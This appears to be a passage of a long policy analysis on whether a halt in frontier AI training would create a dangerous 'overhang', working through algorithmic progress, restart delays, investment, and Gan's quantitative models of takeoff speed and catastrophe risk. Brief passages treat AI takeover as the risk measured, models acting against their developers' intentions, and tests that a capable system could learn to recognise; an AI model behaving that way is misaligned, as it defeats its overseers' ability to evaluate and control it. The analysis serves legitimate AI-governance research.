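They found most of the missing gain by training both kinds of network at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grows with compute. They extrapolate that it was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and 352-fold at the scale of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data added a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale, and improvements that help equally at any scale added a factor of 2.6. The three factors for 2023 multiply to about 3,400, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

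Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have been a few discoveries that became more valuable as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that someone who compares each new model with an LSTM sees the advantage widen every year and credits new methods, even if nobody has found any. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of increasingly large Transformers that all share one improvement. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

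Progress in methods during a halt should be measured against the methods developers have on its first day. Those methods may well work better in a run 16 times as large, but the factor of 16 for chips already covers that gain, and counting it again under methods inflates the gap. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimated that methods improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when model size and the amount of data are fixed, which is close to what a ceiling imposes. The lowest estimate counts only the improvements that work at any scale, a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that this is much lower than other measures of progress.

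| Yearly progress in methods | Growth in methods over three years | Gap under a cap on large runs | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 420 times | 9 months |
| 1.6 times | 4 times | 64 times | 12 months |
| 1.09 times | 1.3 times | 20 times | 15 months |

The gap shrinks by a factor of about twenty from the top row to the bottom, but the remaining delay changes by only six months. If methods progress more slowly, less builds up during the halt, but developers would also have advanced more slowly without one. The uncertainty about methods therefore matters more for the size of the jump than for the time gained.

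The lowest figure is probably too low. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a commercial model. The results for 2023 are therefore long extrapolations, and they are sensitive to small errors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a total of 6,930 from the same research, about twice the current total. The experiments left out the selection of training data. They also left out training models to reason at length before answering, which one estimate equates to a tenfold increase in compute.

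*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that methods matter less than compute at the frontier. Training compute there grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods that all developers shared made compute only 7.5 times as productive. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. During a halt, less efficient developers could therefore gain a great deal from others' know-how even if nobody discovered anything new.

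A cap may also keep researchers from finding new methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some improvements that depend on scale may make small models worse, so researchers who can't test them in a large run might discard them.

Methods that researchers find during a halt may be of little use until there is enough compute to exploit them. The usual formula for capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which methods stop helping once they are ahead of compute. If *A* and *T* both equal 1 on the first day of the halt, and methods then improve 27-fold while compute grows 16-fold, the gap is about 240 under the second formula instead of 420 under the first. With flat spending on chips, it is 27 instead of 140. If the authorities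 froze chip production but allowed research, the gap under the second formula would stay at 1 however many methods researchers or AI agents found.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also considers a different possible explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to do larger ones every year. Under a ceiling, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work below it. We can't tell from the 2012 to 2023 record how many they would find, because the compute available for training grew throughout those years.

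## How fast stored-up inputs would become new capability

Multiplying the growth in chips by the gain from better methods gives the size of an overhang, but not the time developers would need to turn it into a stronger model. The third premise is about that time. If developers needed a few weeks, capability would jump when a halt ended. If they needed as long as the halt had lasted, progress would be delayed but would otherwise look much as it had before.

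### Two models of resumption

In an AI Impacts essay, Stein-Perlman described two simple models of what happens when a leading developer stops enlarging its training runs for a while and then resumes. In the first, called full catch-up, progress follows an underlying curve that keeps rising during the halt, because capability on any date depends on the chips and methods available on that date. After resuming, the developer soon reaches the level it would have reached without the halt.

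In the second model, progress resumes at the old rate, with no jump. Each advance depends on the one before it, so a 12-month halt makes every later advance 12 months late. In the opening section's arithmetic, this means that *k* is 1 and developers never use up what they have stored, whereas full catch-up means that *b* is 1 and *k* is very large.

What a company loses by halting alone also depends on the model. Under full catch-up, a leader that stops for six months recovers its lead soon after it resumes, while under the second model it never makes up the lost time. Opponents of halts sometimes warn both that a company would permanently lose its lead and that capabilities would jump when a halt ended, but in their pure forms these warnings rely on different models.

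Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the models but does not know where. It would help to know how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, capability mostly follows compute, and a developer that suddenly has the chips will soon have the capability. If it would have been far worse, something else that accumulated in the following years must matter too. That would be partly better methods, which can also build up during a halt, and partly experience with large training runs, which can't.

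Another question is what would stop a developer from immediately doing a 10²⁸ FLOP training run, about 20 times the size of Grok 4's. At one extreme, developers can convert money into compute efficiently, and capability depends only on compute. At the other, compute far beyond the scale of any past run is almost worthless because nobody yet knows how to use it. Stein-Perlman again expects something in between.

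### What slows a restart

By the end of the three-year cap on large training runs described in the previous section, developers have about 16 times as many chips. Suppose one of them wants to use the whole gain in a single run.

A developer that jumps to a run 16 times larger skips the scales in between, so it meets the faults of all of them at once, in a run too expensive to repeat. It can avoid this by first doing a run at a sixteenth of the full size and then one at a quarter, fixing the faults that appear at each scale before moving to the next. If the full run takes 90 days on the whole cluster, the smaller ones take about 6 and 22. They add only about 28 days of computing, so most of the extra delay comes from the time people need to study each result and decide what to change.

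Untested methods are harder to put to use quickly. Some will fail in a large run, or help only in combination with others. A developer with thirty candidates can't try every combination at full scale, so it would probably put the few it trusts most into the first run and leave the others for later models. The algorithmic part of the overhang would then turn into capability over several generations of models, even if the hardware part did so all at once.

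The chips also have to work together. A run 16 times the size of Grok 4's needs about 2.6 million of them for 90 days. No site is large enough yet, though Meta's Hyperion might be by 2028. A developer could instead use half as many chips for twice as long, or split the run among several sites, with slower connections between them. If it had spent the halt serving customers, its chips might also be spread over many places and committed under contracts that it couldn't end right away.

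Some of the researchers who know how to do all this may have left. Stein-Perlman lists progress itself among the things that help a developer attract and keep talented people. How many leave depends a good deal on how the halt is designed. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a version in which a company stops capability research but moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resumes training if others do not follow its example. The company loses less by halting this way, and it can also restart quickly more easily, since the same people can move back. They would be out of practice after several years, though perhaps not after six months. AI systems that already do part of the research are easier to keep, because a company can store a model and run it again later.

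Some kinds of halt would leave developers' chips running. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggested that the government could stop frontier training by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. It noted two gaps in this rule: companies might generate training data early and save it, and engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run. A developer with its data ready and its chips running could resume training sooner than one that had switched its chips off.

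All these obstacles slow developers in using the inputs they have. Developers may also fail to catch up fully because the old trend partly depended on progress itself. New models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and produce data on how people use them. These effects weaken during a halt, so some of the inputs developers expected may never be produced. Stein-Perlman also mentions an effect in the other direction, which is that frightening new capabilities can turn companies and governments against further development. A halt would postpone that reaction along with the capabilities.

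If developers still have money and staff, the obstacles seem to delay a restart by months rather than years. A return to the old trend within weeks is therefore very unlikely, but the obstacles give no reason to expect a developer with 16 times the chips to progress only as fast as before.

### Whether investors would come back

In a November post on the forum LessWrong, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argued that investment would not last through a halt. In wolajacy's view, only two fundamental forces drive AI. One is Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and the other is growing investment, which depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the market. A halt would break that momentum, which is difficult to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest dry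 up. Only Moore's law would then push AI forward.

The growth rates in the previous section partly support this, since cheaper computing power accounts for only a small part of the growth in the largest training runs. Most of the remaining growth would stop if investors left. But the argument leaves out better methods, which have also contributed a great deal and which researchers can look for on smaller budgets.

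An AI winter is close to the opposite of an overhang. Developers would end the halt with little money for a large training run and many of their staff gone, and progress might resume more slowly than before. Opponents of halts can worry about both outcomes, since nobody knows which would happen, but evidence that makes one more likely makes the other less likely. The two sides have also switched positions since 2023, when defenders of a halt said it would reduce demand for chips.

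The "Jensen Huang crisis" of November 2026, when the head of Nvidia lost his post within days of a board investigation becoming public, is wolajacy's evidence that markets scare easily. DoNews' *黄仁勋想回来，AI却回不去了* (2026), a Chinese trade column, described a sharp fall in AI companies' valuations around the same time, but reported that business customers had not cancelled their AI budgets. The data-centre company IREN was signing contracts in which some customers paid up to 90% of the chips' cost in advance. Share prices can evidently fall a long way without demand falling too, at least for a few weeks.

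Other figures in the same column support wolajacy's view. Nvidia's guarantees for data-centre land, power and buildings, including those tied to the developer SB Energy, exposed it to as much as $108.5 billion. Nvidia also gave some large buyers more time to pay. If a halt damaged confidence in one such company, projects that relied on its credit could stop even if their customers still wanted the computing power.

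The main reply to the winter argument is that companies already earn large revenues from finished models. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a developer would stop paying for training runs and use all its chips to serve customers. In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) observed that developers must fund repeated research cycles while building capacity for rapidly growing demand, and that a coordinated slowdown could relieve some of this financial strain. Hsiao found no public evidence that this was why the developers' leaders had called for one. A halt might therefore improve the companies' finances at first.

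How long the improvement would last is less clear. Investors value these companies for expected growth as well as current sales. If the leading models stopped improving, other developers could catch up and charge less. The leaders would still have revenue, but they might keep less of it as profit, and a company with thin margins would struggle to pay for a much larger training run as soon as a halt ended.

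Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would fail to restart AI for an extremely long time. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again, and argues that people will remember the technology if it is so valuable. This is a good answer to the fear that a halt would end AI development forever, but it doesn't rule out a winter of five or ten years.

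Revenue seems more likely than not to survive a halt of a year or less, because customers would still need the products they already use and much of the spending on data centres is already committed. If it does, that money would also pay for the chips that developers would use after the halt.

### A model of an interrupted takeoff

Many writers expect the greatest danger during takeoff. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled this period with an equation for the speed of progress:

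*dF*/*dt* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *F* is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. *t* is time in months, so *dF*/*dt* is the capability gained per month. *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share the developer uses for capability research. In Gan's main scenario, *x* is one half.

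The square root means that four times as much research compute makes research only twice as fast. The last symbol, *φ*(*F*), is the model's own research ability, which grows tenfold between *F* = 0 and *F* = 1. Gan sets its starting value so that takeoff without a halt lasts 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Over those 18 months compute grows eightfold, which alone makes research 2.8 times as fast, and the tenfold gain in research ability raises that to 28 times. As a result, the second half of the capability range takes only about the last three months.

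In Gan's model, stored-up compute only makes progress faster, whereas in the previous section's formulas more compute immediately meant more capability. A developer still has to do the research that leads from one level to the next, however many chips it has saved up, so capability never jumps instantly.

Suppose a halt begins on the first day of takeoff and lasts 12 months, while compute keeps doubling every six months. Research speed depends on the square root of compute, so the part of it that comes from compute doubles every 12 months. Reaching any given capability takes a fixed amount of research effort. Without a halt, the effort accumulated after *t* months is proportional to 2^(*t*/12) − 1, so the whole 18-month takeoff takes 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units. During the halt, the developer forgoes 2^(12/12) − 1, or 1 unit.

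To make up for this, a level of capability that would have arrived in month *t*₀ arrives in a later month *t*, where

2^(*t*/12) = 2^(*t*₀/12) + 1

For the end of takeoff, *t*₀ is 18 and the right-hand side is about 3.83, which gives *t* = 23.2. Subtracting the 12-month halt leaves about 11.2 months of active development, compared with 18 without a halt. If development resumed at the old rate, takeoff would end in month 30. Gan gives the remaining delay as 5.2 months. The 11.2 months of active development and the results below are calculated from the equation.

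The halt shortens the early part of takeoff most. At restart, the developer has four times as much compute as it had when it first reached the same capability, so it works twice as fast. By the end of takeoff, it is only about 1.35 times as fast as it would have been at that capability without a halt. It covers the first half of the capability range in 9.1 months instead of 15.1, and the second half in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. If a year-long halt instead began when the developer was halfway up the range, the second half would take 1.5 months.

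The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and adjusts the starting value of *φ* so that takeoff without a halt keeps its stated length.

| Change to Gan's scenario | Takeoff without a halt | Takeoff ends, after a 12-month halt | Active development | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | Month 23.2 | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
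| Compute stands still during the halt | 18 months | Month 30 | 18 months | 12 months |
| Compute grows 2.5 times a year, not 4 | 18 months | Month 24.7 | 12.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 18 months | Month 20.8 | 8.8 months | 2.8 months |
| Faster takeoff | 9 months | Month 17.1 | 5.1 months | 8.1 months |
| Slower takeoff | 36 months | Month 38.0 | 26.0 months | 2.0 months |

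The most important assumption, which Gan lists among the limits of the analysis, is that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. If compute instead stops growing during the halt and then grows as before, the model shows no compression, and progress resumes at the old rate. The 2.5-fold growth in the third row is the previous section's estimate for the world's stock of chips. A single developer might increase its compute by more than that by taking a larger share of the stock.

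The exponent of one half matters almost as much. Gan calls it illustrative, and nobody has measured it for research that AI systems do themselves. The length of takeoff is also uncertain. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have medians between 9 and 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The developer has time to recover nearly all the delay in a long takeoff. More of the delay remains if takeoff is short, but the rest of development then happens in about five months.

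In the model, a developer also restarts instantly, with half of all its accumulated chips doing research from the first day. If it instead needs three more months to assemble its chips and staff, takeoff ends in month 24.9, only 1.6 months later, because compute keeps growing during the preparations. Active development falls to 9.9 months. Obstacles to restarting therefore delay the end of takeoff slightly, but they also make takeoff more abrupt if the supply of chips keeps growing.

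The equation also assumes that a halt completely stops the discovery of methods, because capability and the research ability that goes with it both stay constant. This assumption would instead make the predicted catch-up too slow if small experiments continued or a rival published its results.

Progress can continue at its old rate after compute has grown, but only if someone chooses to limit it. Gan shows that, after a year's halt, a developer could follow its original path exactly a year late by using one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. A company in a race would be unlikely to do this unless a rule required it.

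### When an international agreement ends

A long agreement leaves far more stored-up compute than a one-year national halt. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before China caught up, while an international agreement might buy years or even decades. It warns that such an agreement could leave a lot of compute unused for capabilities, which could make takeoff very fast once the agreement ended. The group itself supports such an agreement, and its own plan is the main target of this objection.

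Davidson made that objection in Forethought's essay on "dry tinder". Plan A stops software progress from about 2030, just before AI could start improving itself rapidly, but lets the world's compute keep growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson accepts that the extra chips could help make AI safer, but says they would also dramatically speed up an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI) if the deal broke down.

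Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose the deal collapses when compute has grown a hundredfold, and a developer then begins takeoff with the same share of the world's chips as before. Its research is ten times as fast from the start, and the 18-month takeoff lasts about 2.9 months. With ten thousand times the compute, it lasts about ten days. That is hard to believe, because a single large training run now takes longer, and at some point the time needed for each experiment would limit progress instead of the supply of chips. Still, more compute would shorten takeoff whatever the exact figures, and a takeoff of a few months would already be far shorter than the one the deal was meant to avoid.

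To deter racing, the deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips if it was willing to lose its own in return. A country that broke the deal to race could expect to lose the chips that made racing attractive. If it raced anyway and the other side carried out the threat, takeoff would at least begin with much less compute.

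If compute had grown ten-thousandfold, getting back to an 18-month takeoff would mean destroying 99.99% of it, including any chips that a government had hidden. Destroying 99% would still leave a hundred times the original amount, enough for a takeoff of about three months on the same calculation.

The threat also requires a government that is willing to sacrifice its own data centres over a suspected violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan explains the stalemate in detail but contains no real procedures for making decisions. The threat also deters only a country that would break the deal against the other's wishes. If both governments lost interest and let the agreement lapse, neither would have a reason to destroy anything, and their companies would restart with all the chips intact.

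*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes much of Davidson's point. A halt that fails to reduce the risk of an AI takeover can leave the world worse off, because it may have used up political support and the leaders' lead while the stock of chips grew. Even a well-managed slowdown could do harm if nobody dealt with that stock. The piece still considers a simple slowdown probably better than none, but expects more to depend on how well governments manage it than on whether they attempt one.

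## Whether a delayed jump is more dangerous than steady progress

In the previous section's example, a 12-month halt delays the end of takeoff by about five months but shortens takeoff from 18 months to about 11. The fourth premise of the overhang argument is that this later but faster takeoff makes the world less safe. The premise is false if faster progress adds little danger, or if people use the halt well enough to offset the added danger.

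### What people lose in a jump

After a halt, safety researchers have less time with the models they most need to study. In Gan's scenario, the upper half of the capability range accounts for three quarters of the danger. Developers cross that half in 2.9 months without a halt and in 2.1 months after one, so researchers lose a little over three weeks, more than a quarter of the time they would have had.

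Faster progress after a halt gives governments less time to react. Suppose a regulator needs one month to recognise a new danger and another to stop development, and the danger appears as developers enter the upper half of the range. The regulator would have about four weeks to spare without the halt, but only about three days after it. The time available falls by little more than a quarter, but the regulator still needs two months, so nearly all of its margin disappears.

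During a pause, the rest of society loses practice at adapting to AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, listed the overhang among 14 ways a pause could backfire. He was concerned about the jump itself, and also that people would not have had the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous models and nobody can govern them. Bostrom did not estimate how likely any of this is.

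People would still have plenty to adapt to during a halt. In an interview that Reed summarized, the speaker said existing AI has a large "product overhang" and thought society could spend years learning to use it better even if nobody trained new models. A society that has adapted to today's models is probably better prepared for the next ones, but it can't practise with systems that don't exist yet. After a long halt, several generations of them may arrive close together.

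### What people gain from the halt

Some preparation takes months or years no matter which models are available. Legislatures have to pass laws, agencies have to hire and train inspectors, and developers have to protect their models against theft. A halt gives all of them more time. Safety researchers get more time too, but how much they can do with it depends on the models they have.

Bostrom's paper is mostly about this question of timing. It considers only the interests of people alive today, so deaths from disease and ageing weigh heavily against each year of waiting. In its later models, safety research moves at a moderate pace until developers have AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas. Research then speeds up greatly for a few weeks or months because researchers can test the real system. It stays fast for about a year, then slows as the easier problems run out. Under a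 wide range of assumptions, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Bostrom summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but added that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He expects a halt of a given length to improve safety much more if it comes late than if it comes early. He thinks a badly run halt could do more harm than good, but does not hold that an overhang makes every halt a mistake.

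*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) is more supportive of restraint. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay lists overhangs as a possible harm to "a civilization that hasn't adapted to built-up AI progress", but Carlsmith is more worried about concentrated power and about losing ground to authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks even a temporary slowdown could make a significant difference, and that its first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

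Carlsmith also objects to Bostrom leaving out future generations. He roughly estimates that an average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile if each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which he thinks is quite easy to achieve for at least some years.

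He warns against thinking of restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would rather have developers get approval for each new level of capability, with the restrictions still in force at the next level. If that worked, developers could not put all their stored-up progress to use at once.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan puts a number on the danger of a faster restart, which Bostrom and Carlsmith do not, using a model that separates two sources of risk. State hazard is the risk per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. It adds up for as long as people use the model, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a more capable model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It adds up with each gain in capability. The distinction comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,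 and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* uses "transition risk" for what Bostrom called "step risk".

Gan combines them in one equation:

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *dF*/*dt*] × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *λ* is the risk per month of a catastrophe, which for Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. *F* is the capability of the best model, as before. *h*(*F*) is the state hazard at that capability. *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying *k*(*F*) by the speed of progress gives a risk per month. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves both hazards.

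Adding up *λ* over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). In the scenario without a halt, this probability is assumed to be 75%, so *H* is 1.386. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of only 5% to 10%. Gan also assumes that state and step hazard each make up half of the total.

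If developers go at half speed, they spend twice as long at each level of capability, so state hazard doubles. Step hazard stays the same because they make the same gains. During a complete halt there is no step hazard, but the existing model's state hazard continues.

### A halt during which nobody learns anything

Suppose first that safety research produces no useful knowledge, before or after the halt. The halt then can't make any model safer and can only change how long each one is the most capable in the world.

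If a 12-month halt begins on the first day of takeoff, developers keep the least dangerous model in the scenario for an extra year. Its state hazard is 0.00235 a month, so the wait adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard.

When developers resume, the compute they have gained lets them spend half as long at the first levels as they would have without a halt, and about a quarter less time at the last ones. This reduces state hazard by 0.201 but does not change step hazard. Cumulative hazard falls by a net 0.173, from 1.386 to 1.213, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%.

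In this case the overhang makes the world safer. If developers resumed at their old pace, the halt would only add a year of exposure, and the probability would rise by about 0.7 points. Slowing development throughout, without a halt, would be worse still. One such rule in Gan's paper limits capability research to 7.7% of compute, which makes takeoff last 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, that rule raises the probability by 5.4 points, because people live with dangerous models for longer.

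A later halt is less useful because developers stop at a more dangerous model. Starting later hardly changes the hazard they avoid afterwards, but it increases the hazard of waiting. The two hazards are equal for a halt that starts 12.8 months into takeoff, and any later halt raises the risk.

The size of the effect depends on the assumed 75% risk from the whole takeoff. If that risk were 10% and everything else stayed in proportion, the early halt would reduce it by only about 1.2 percentage points. Gan's main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. If the most capable systems stayed dangerous for years, saving a few months on the way to them would matter much less.

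### If hazard rises faster than speed

Gan's result also depends on step hazard (the risk per month from new steps) being proportional to speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the hazard but halves its duration, so the total risk from new steps stays the same. Gan acknowledges that a faster catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally, and identifies this as the worry behind the overhang argument.

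*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives the general rule. If hazard per month is proportional to speed to the power *ζ*, the total hazard of covering a given stretch of technology is proportional to speed to the power *ζ* − 1. Going faster therefore raises the total risk from new steps if *ζ* is more than 1, leaves it unchanged if *ζ* is 1, and lowers it if *ζ* is less than 1.

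*ζ* could plausibly be above or below 1. The regulator with a fixed reaction time suggests a value above 1, as does a team of testers that can examine only one new model a month, because if two arrive, one goes unchecked. A value below 1 is also plausible because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, some safeguards cover many experiments at once. Monitoring waste water for new diseases protects against every biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI development has both kinds of safeguard, and nobody has measured *ζ* for it.

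Suppose step hazard accumulates in proportion to the square of speed (*ζ* = 2), and the risk without a halt is still 75%. After the 12-month halt, the risk of each step rises in proportion to the developers' extra speed, so it is doubled at first and about 35% higher at the end. Most of the danger lies near the end, so total step hazard rises by about 41%, or 0.287, which is more than the 0.173 that the halt removed. Cumulative hazard comes to 1.500, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 78%.

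In this example, the sign flips when *ζ* is about 1.6, so hazard has to rise much more than proportionally with speed before an early halt does harm.

A value above 1 also makes uneven progress worse than steady progress over the same period. Suppose developers could cover a stretch of capability steadily in 12 months. If they stop for six months and then go twice as fast, they finish on the same day. Both routes carry the same step hazard under the proportional rule, but stopping and then rushing carries twice as much under the square rule. This is probably the best support for the fourth premise, though it counts only against a halt that ends in a rush, not against a steady slowdown of the same length.

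Governments might respond to faster progress by tightening safety rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if governments do this optimally, and have already started to limit the danger, the dividing line for *ζ* rises from 1 to 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1). Here *β* measures how strongly hazard falls when society gives up consumption for safety, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The model requires *β* to be more than 1, so if *γ* is 2, faster progress would be safer even under the square rule. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model overstates this effect because it treats each safety measure as covering all experiments at once. The model also assumes that policy keeps up with technology, which people doubt would happen after a sudden restart.

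The later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes this to mean that slowing technology usually makes disaster more likely. But it also quotes the paper's exception that faster growth increases the risk from new steps if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The earlier version's main argument assumes that all technologies speed up together, but the paper notes that it may be better to hold back some while advancing others. A halt on AI alone would do this if work on vaccines and other protective technologies continued.

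### How much safety research could offset

The calculations so far assume that nobody learns anything during the halt, which is very pessimistic. Gan's main scenario includes safety research that works, at a rate derived from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. The group thought that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40%. Gan represented this policy as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with no growth in compute and the usual 5% of it going to safety research. He then calculated how fast researchers would have to learn for the probability to fall that far.

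At the rate Gan chose, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year removes about 64%. This is not evidence that a pause would work, because Gan chose the rate to make the pause work this well. It does show how an overhang compares with safety research as strong as some forecasters expect. Under the square rule, the overhang raised cumulative hazard by about 8%, compared with the 64% cut in later hazard from a year of research.

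However, that comparison overstates the halt's benefit, because the factor of 0.36 applies in full only if developers resume at their old pace. When developers catch up, researchers have less time to learn during takeoff. By the end of takeoff, researchers have had only 5.2 more months than they would have had without a halt, which multiplies hazard by about 0.64.

Gan's equations can combine the two effects. Without a halt, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. An early 12-month halt lowers it to 40% if developers return to their old pace afterward. If they instead catch up as fast as their compute allows, the halt lowers it to 52% when step hazard is proportional to speed, and to 59% under the square rule. The faster restart therefore removes a good part of the halt's benefit, but the risk is still much lower than without a halt. Under the square rule, the halt would break even if safety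 research were only about 15% as productive as Gan assumes.

Developers could also do more safety research during the halt. If they move all their capability-research compute into safety research, its share of compute rises from 5% to 55%. Gan assumes steeply diminishing returns, so researchers learn only 2.16 times as fast, but that still greatly reduces the risk. If a halt of this kind begins in month 1.5, the probability of catastrophe is 20% even when developers restart at full speed. In an all-customer halt, like the AI Futures Project's proposal to spend all compute on serving the public, researchers learn at only half the usual rate, from whatever they can observe in deployed models.

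### Whether the knowledge applies to stronger models

The figures above are based on the assumption that everything researchers learn during the halt still applies to later models. Critics of the 2023 pause proposal disputed this, arguing that researchers learn little about powerful AI from weaker systems. Bostrom relies on a milder version of the critics' argument when he describes a burst of progress after AGI arrives.

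Gan tests this by assuming that half of the knowledge fades during takeoff. A 12-month halt that moves research compute to safety then reduces the probability by 44 points instead of 60. If safety research also becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to start the halt moves from the first day to month 9.2, as Bostrom's argument would suggest. But starting then reduces the probability by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for starting immediately, so the timing of the halt matters less than whether it happens.

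In these tests, developers return to their old pace after the halt. If they catch up instead, it matters much more whether the knowledge carries over. The table uses the same equations and the same 5% of compute for safety research. What researchers learn after the restart counts in full.

| Share of the halt's safety knowledge that helps with later models | Probability of catastrophe if step hazard is proportional to speed | Probability of catastrophe if it goes with the square of speed |
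|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 59% |
| Half | 70% | 78% |
| None | 87% | 92% |
| No halt | 75% | 75% |

If none of the knowledge carries over, the halt does serious harm even under the proportional rule, because researchers reach the most dangerous models with 11 months of relevant work instead of 18. This is much worse than the 70% in the case where safety research achieves nothing, because here the research works and the rush leaves less time for it. Under the proportional rule, the halt breaks even if about 37% of what researchers learn during it stays useful. Under the square rule, about 58% has to stay useful.

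These thresholds don't seem very high. Better protection against theft, trained inspectors and methods for supervising AI systems should mostly remain useful when the model changes. Fixes for one model's faults may not, nor may tests that a more capable system could learn to recognise. The speaker in Reed's interview argued that experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence "from below". That is also a problem under steady progress, since researchers must always study the present model to prepare for the next. A halt makes it worse only to the extent that developers then jump further ahead of the models researchers know.

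How far developers jump when a halt ends depends partly on how long it lasted. In Gan's scenario, a three-year halt at the start of takeoff would leave them with enough compute to go through the whole takeoff in 3.6 months. Compute would grow at the same rate throughout the halt, but researchers using the time to prepare would probably learn less in the third year than in the first, because they would be studying the same models and would already have solved the easier problems.

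## Why a known end date rewards preparing to race

The calculations so far mostly cover one developer that restarts as fast as its compute allows. After a real halt, several developers would restart at the same time, and each would want to be first. The fifth premise of the overhang argument is that a known end date encourages them to spend the halt preparing. More of them would then be racing from the start, and each would have less time for safety.

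### What developers can prepare within the law

A halt that only caps large training runs forbids the run itself and almost none of the work that leads up to it.

| Preparation | What it saves when the halt ends | Other use during the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Waiting for deliveries when every rival is ordering | Serving customers |
| Power and buildings | About two years, for the largest sites | Serving customers |
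| Training data | Months of collecting, generating and filtering | Training models below the ceiling |
| Staff | Hiring in competition with every rival | Products and safety research |
| Small experiments | Choosing between untested methods | Making existing models cheaper to run |
| Written plans for a large run | Decisions about the model's design, the order of test runs and what to do when chips fail | None |

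Nearly everything in the table has another use, so an inspector would struggle to tell a company that is preparing to race from one that is serving its customers. The company itself may not have decided whether to race, since it can build a data centre for customers and choose later whether to train models there. Only the written plan has no other use, and it is the cheapest item and the easiest to hide.

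A halt that also covered research or chip production would prevent some kinds of preparation, but no halt is likely to stop people from planning for the first day after it ends.

### How a halt shrinks the lead

A cap on the size of training runs constrains the leader first. Suppose the cap equals the leader's largest run, and another company's largest run is an eighth as big. If that company enlarges its runs fivefold a year, the rate at which the largest runs have grown since 2020, it reaches the cap in about 15 months. A company that starts at 1/125 of the cap gets there in three years, if it can raise the money. Meanwhile, the leader can keep improving its methods, but it can't stay ahead with larger runs.

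Rivals also learn from the leader. In a companion to the paper on takeoff, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a follower that advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

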